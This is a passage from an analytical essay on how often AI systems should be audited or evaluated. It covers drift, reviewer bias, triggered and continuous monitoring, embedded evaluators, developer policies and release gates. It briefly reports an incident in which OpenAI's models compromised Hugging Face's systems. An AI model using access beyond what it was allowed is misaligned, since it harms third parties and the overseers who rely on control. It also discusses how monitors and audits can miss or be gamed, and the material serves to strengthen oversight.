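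Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a recommended interval, because they did not know what a batch or the resulting uncertainty cost the company. Five weeks is therefore not a recommendation. But the formula can also be used in reverse, to find what uncertainty must cost for a given interval to be best. Reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If that was the whole cost of a batch, evaluating every two weeks was best only if uncertainty as large as the biggest update cost micro1 about $10,000 a week. A manager may find that weekly cost easier to judge than κ.

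### When a new reviewer looks like a change in the system

A second reviewer joined micro1's evaluations on May 21 and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. The new reviewer scored about half of each later batch, which lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. Between May 9 and August 10, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the raw scores showed almost no trend.

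A single correction for strictness would not have solved the problem. The second reviewer was much harsher than the first about slow responses, but agreed about frozen video and flagged critical failures in fewer interviews (2.0% compared with 5.0%).

Zhang and Esposito recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch, so that analysts can estimate the gap between them for each aspect. Double scoring would not reveal a change in standards that all reviewers shared. The same precaution applies when an AI model does the scoring, because a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer.

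*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests rotating outside evaluators between reviews to protect their independence. But if a new team reports twice as many failures as the old one, the system may have become worse or the team may be stricter. Having both teams examine some of the same material during the handover would help distinguish these explanations.

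### Evaluation is worthless if nobody can act on it

Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation has no value in their model if repairs cannot depend on its results. Suppose a system has two suspected faults, only one of which is real, and either is equally likely to be the real one. The real fault will cost the company 10 unless it is repaired, and each repair costs 1.

| Illustration (invented numbers): repairs the company can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Gain with evaluation | Value of evaluation |
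|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Evaluation is most valuable when the company can make only one repair and has to choose between two suspected faults. If it could make two repairs, it could fix both, so evaluation would only save it an unnecessary repair.

micro1 received evaluation findings every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito take the gap between findings and updates as a sign that repairs were a tighter constraint than information, although bundling changes into fewer updates would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the constraint, weekly evaluations would have added little.

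Their model includes only the developer's own repairs. An outside audit can still be useful when the developer does nothing, because customers can stop using the system or a regulator can restrict it. The interval between audits should then depend on how quickly customers or the regulator can act.

### Schedules, triggers and continuous monitoring

A calendar schedule is easy to plan, and audits that use the same methods each time are easy to compare. But a change made the day after an audit goes unexamined until the next one. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the date can prepare for it, for instance by selecting which documents the auditors see. Nuclear and food-safety inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Such visits would be harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need to vet auditors and supervise their access to sensitive systems.

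Auditors can instead re-evaluate a system when a particular event occurs. The triggers Charnock and colleagues list are large gains in capability, new tools or permissions for AI agents, changes to monitoring, serious incidents and failed safeguards. This approach focuses effort on the times when old evidence is most likely to be out of date. But often only the developer can see that a trigger has occurred, so auditors depend on the developer to tell them promptly. Reviews triggered by incidents also come only after something has gone wrong.

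A changing system needs scheduled evaluations as well as those triggered by events such as updates. In micro1's record, the largest jump in the agent's score came seven weeks after the latest recorded update, so evaluating only after updates would have missed it. Zhang and Esposito suggest evaluating routinely after each known update and using the unexplained drift to set the time between other evaluations.

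In continuous monitoring, software constantly checks a live system and alerts people when something looks wrong. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating this as a statistical problem. Auditors would set a requirement, such as a limit on unfair decisions, and continually estimate the risk that the system has violated it.

Agreeing on which property to monitor is difficult. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same thing for every group. More frequent monitoring would not have settled that dispute.

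Monitoring can also miss problems that nobody specified. In a test version of micro1's agent, a reviewer's average overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the scores for the nine listed aspects barely changed. An automated check of those aspects would probably have missed the drop.

False alarms also limit how often a system can be re-evaluated. Suppose software checks 20 properties every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. People will have to investigate one false alarm every five days on average, even if the system never changes.

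### Different intervals for different parts of a company

A company's board changes much more slowly than its software, so a single interval makes little sense for the whole company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose re-evaluating each part at a rate that matches how fast it changes.

| What auditors examine | How often |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security and incident response | In depth, for example once or twice a year |
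| Training runs, releases and incidents | When they happen |
| Live behaviour, configuration and patterns of use | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

The square-root formula supports this arrangement. If two parts cost the same to evaluate and matter equally, one that drifts a sixteenth as fast needs evaluating a quarter as often. Brundage and colleagues say that how often to evaluate should also depend on the risk, which corresponds to κ in the formula.

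They also want certificates to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Each certificate would specify the model version, its safety settings and how people can use it. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until auditors had reviewed it. But specialists have not agreed on what counts as material. If every small change to a prompt counted, certificates would rarely be valid for long, while a high threshold would let many small changes accumulate without review.

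*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) reports that organisations typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries. Each one can take several weeks of interviews, document requests and demonstrations, followed by work to track fixes. Too many audits cause "assurance fatigue" in the people being audited and take engineers away from safety work.

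Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If auditors had started one on the day Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, they would have finished only two to four weeks before Mythos 5.2 replaced it.

Gomez and colleagues also find that audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and are the most expensive to renew, because they require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of governance are cheaper, and their findings last longer. In the formula, a higher cost lengthens the best interval between audits and faster drift shortens it. If a model audit costs four times as much as a governance audit and the model drifts four times as fast, both have the same best interval. The model's interval should still be shorter if its failures are more harmful.

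### The case for continuous embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues argue that AI is changing quickly enough to justify stationing outside evaluators permanently at leading companies. Evaluators could then investigate changes as they happened and check whether fixes continued to work. They would also not have to negotiate access and relearn the company's systems for every visit. Avoiding that repeated work lowers the cost of each additional evaluation in the formula, which shortens the best interval between evaluations.

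Time limits can cut an investigation short. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems. The work took six days because OpenAI agreed to extra visits so the investigators could follow up on open questions.

Other industries use resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and a banking regulator maintains a continuous presence at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Keeping two evaluators at each of five AI companies would require ten full-time staff, more than three times the labour used or planned for the four METR and Apollo assessments compared in the previous section.

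Charnock and colleagues regard periodic reviews as a much weaker substitute for a permanent presence. Until there are enough evaluators for that, they recommend regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after important changes. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Zhang and Esposito point out that, under the formula, constant evaluation is the best policy only if drift is infinitely fast or evaluation is free. The case for continuous human assessment is strongest for systems that change often and could cause severe harm.

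### What developers' policies and the law require

The main policies and laws combine several kinds of deadline. Dates in the table identify the version of each text.

| Policy or law | Main interval or trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI's framework (May 2026) | Evaluation before deployment |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) | Full assessment before release, lighter tests at trigger points, and updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
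| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (September 2025) | Report with each new or substantially modified model, summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and yearly review of the safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Yearly review of the safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audit of compliance |

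The interval for Anthropic's Risk Reports comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still requires these reports. At the pace of this year's Mythos releases, two new versions could appear between reports six months apart. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for each release. That saves work but is safe only if the models are similar in the ways that matter.

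OpenAI ties its assessments mainly to deployment. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgement. These records resemble the certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose, except that OpenAI makes the judgement itself.

Many of these rules do not require a new outside evaluation of the model. A yearly review of a safety framework suits procedures that change slowly, but it does not show whether last month's test results still hold. The Illinois audit likewise checks whether a developer complies with the law. The EU code, however, calls for independent external evaluators to help test models. Developers promise less in their own policies. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using them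 "when available and feasible".

Such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 received zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since revised their policies.

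A three-month interval falls within micro1's range of 1 to 21 weeks, but a six-month interval does not. The comparison is rough because an interviewing agent may drift at a different rate from a leading general-purpose model. To base intervals on evidence, regulators could require developers to measure and publish drift. A developer with stable systems and complete change logs could then justify a longer interval than one whose systems changed for unknown reasons.

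### Slowing or batching releases

Developers can also reduce the need for evaluation by changing their systems less often. One way is to adopt a release gate, a rule that they release a new version only after it passes a stated test.

Suppose each version must pass 3,000 tests without a failure and auditors can check 500 a week. Checking a version then takes six weeks. If the developer releases a version every seven weeks, auditors have one week per release for other work. If it combines its changes into one release every 26 weeks, they have 20 weeks per release.

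Batching also has drawbacks. Users wait longer for improvements, including safety repairs, unless urgent fixes can bypass the gate. Failures arrive in larger groups, which lengthens the repair queue and makes it harder for auditors to identify which change caused them. In April, micro1 introduced a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and extensive new instructions in a single update. The agent's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but critical failures increased by 4.7 percentage points. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the update or a fault in the recording system had caused the increase.

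A gate also needs a rule about repeated attempts. A version that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Auditors should therefore count earlier failed attempts unless they have good evidence that the developer has fixed the cause.

A company that delays a release for long can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI had allowed for a similar exception the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised rules could allow it to release a model with "critical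 risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if the rival's model lacked comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not increase.

This argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a delay of a few weeks, which is unlikely to make a leading developer lose its position. It also gives every company a reason to relax its standards when one does. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A gate that applied to all leading developers would avoid much of this problem, and Anthropic itself favours having third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

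A gate on public release does not cover models that a developer is still testing or using internally, such as those involved in the Hugging Face incident. To prevent incidents like that, a developer would need to apply a gate before giving a model access to tools or networks it could misuse.
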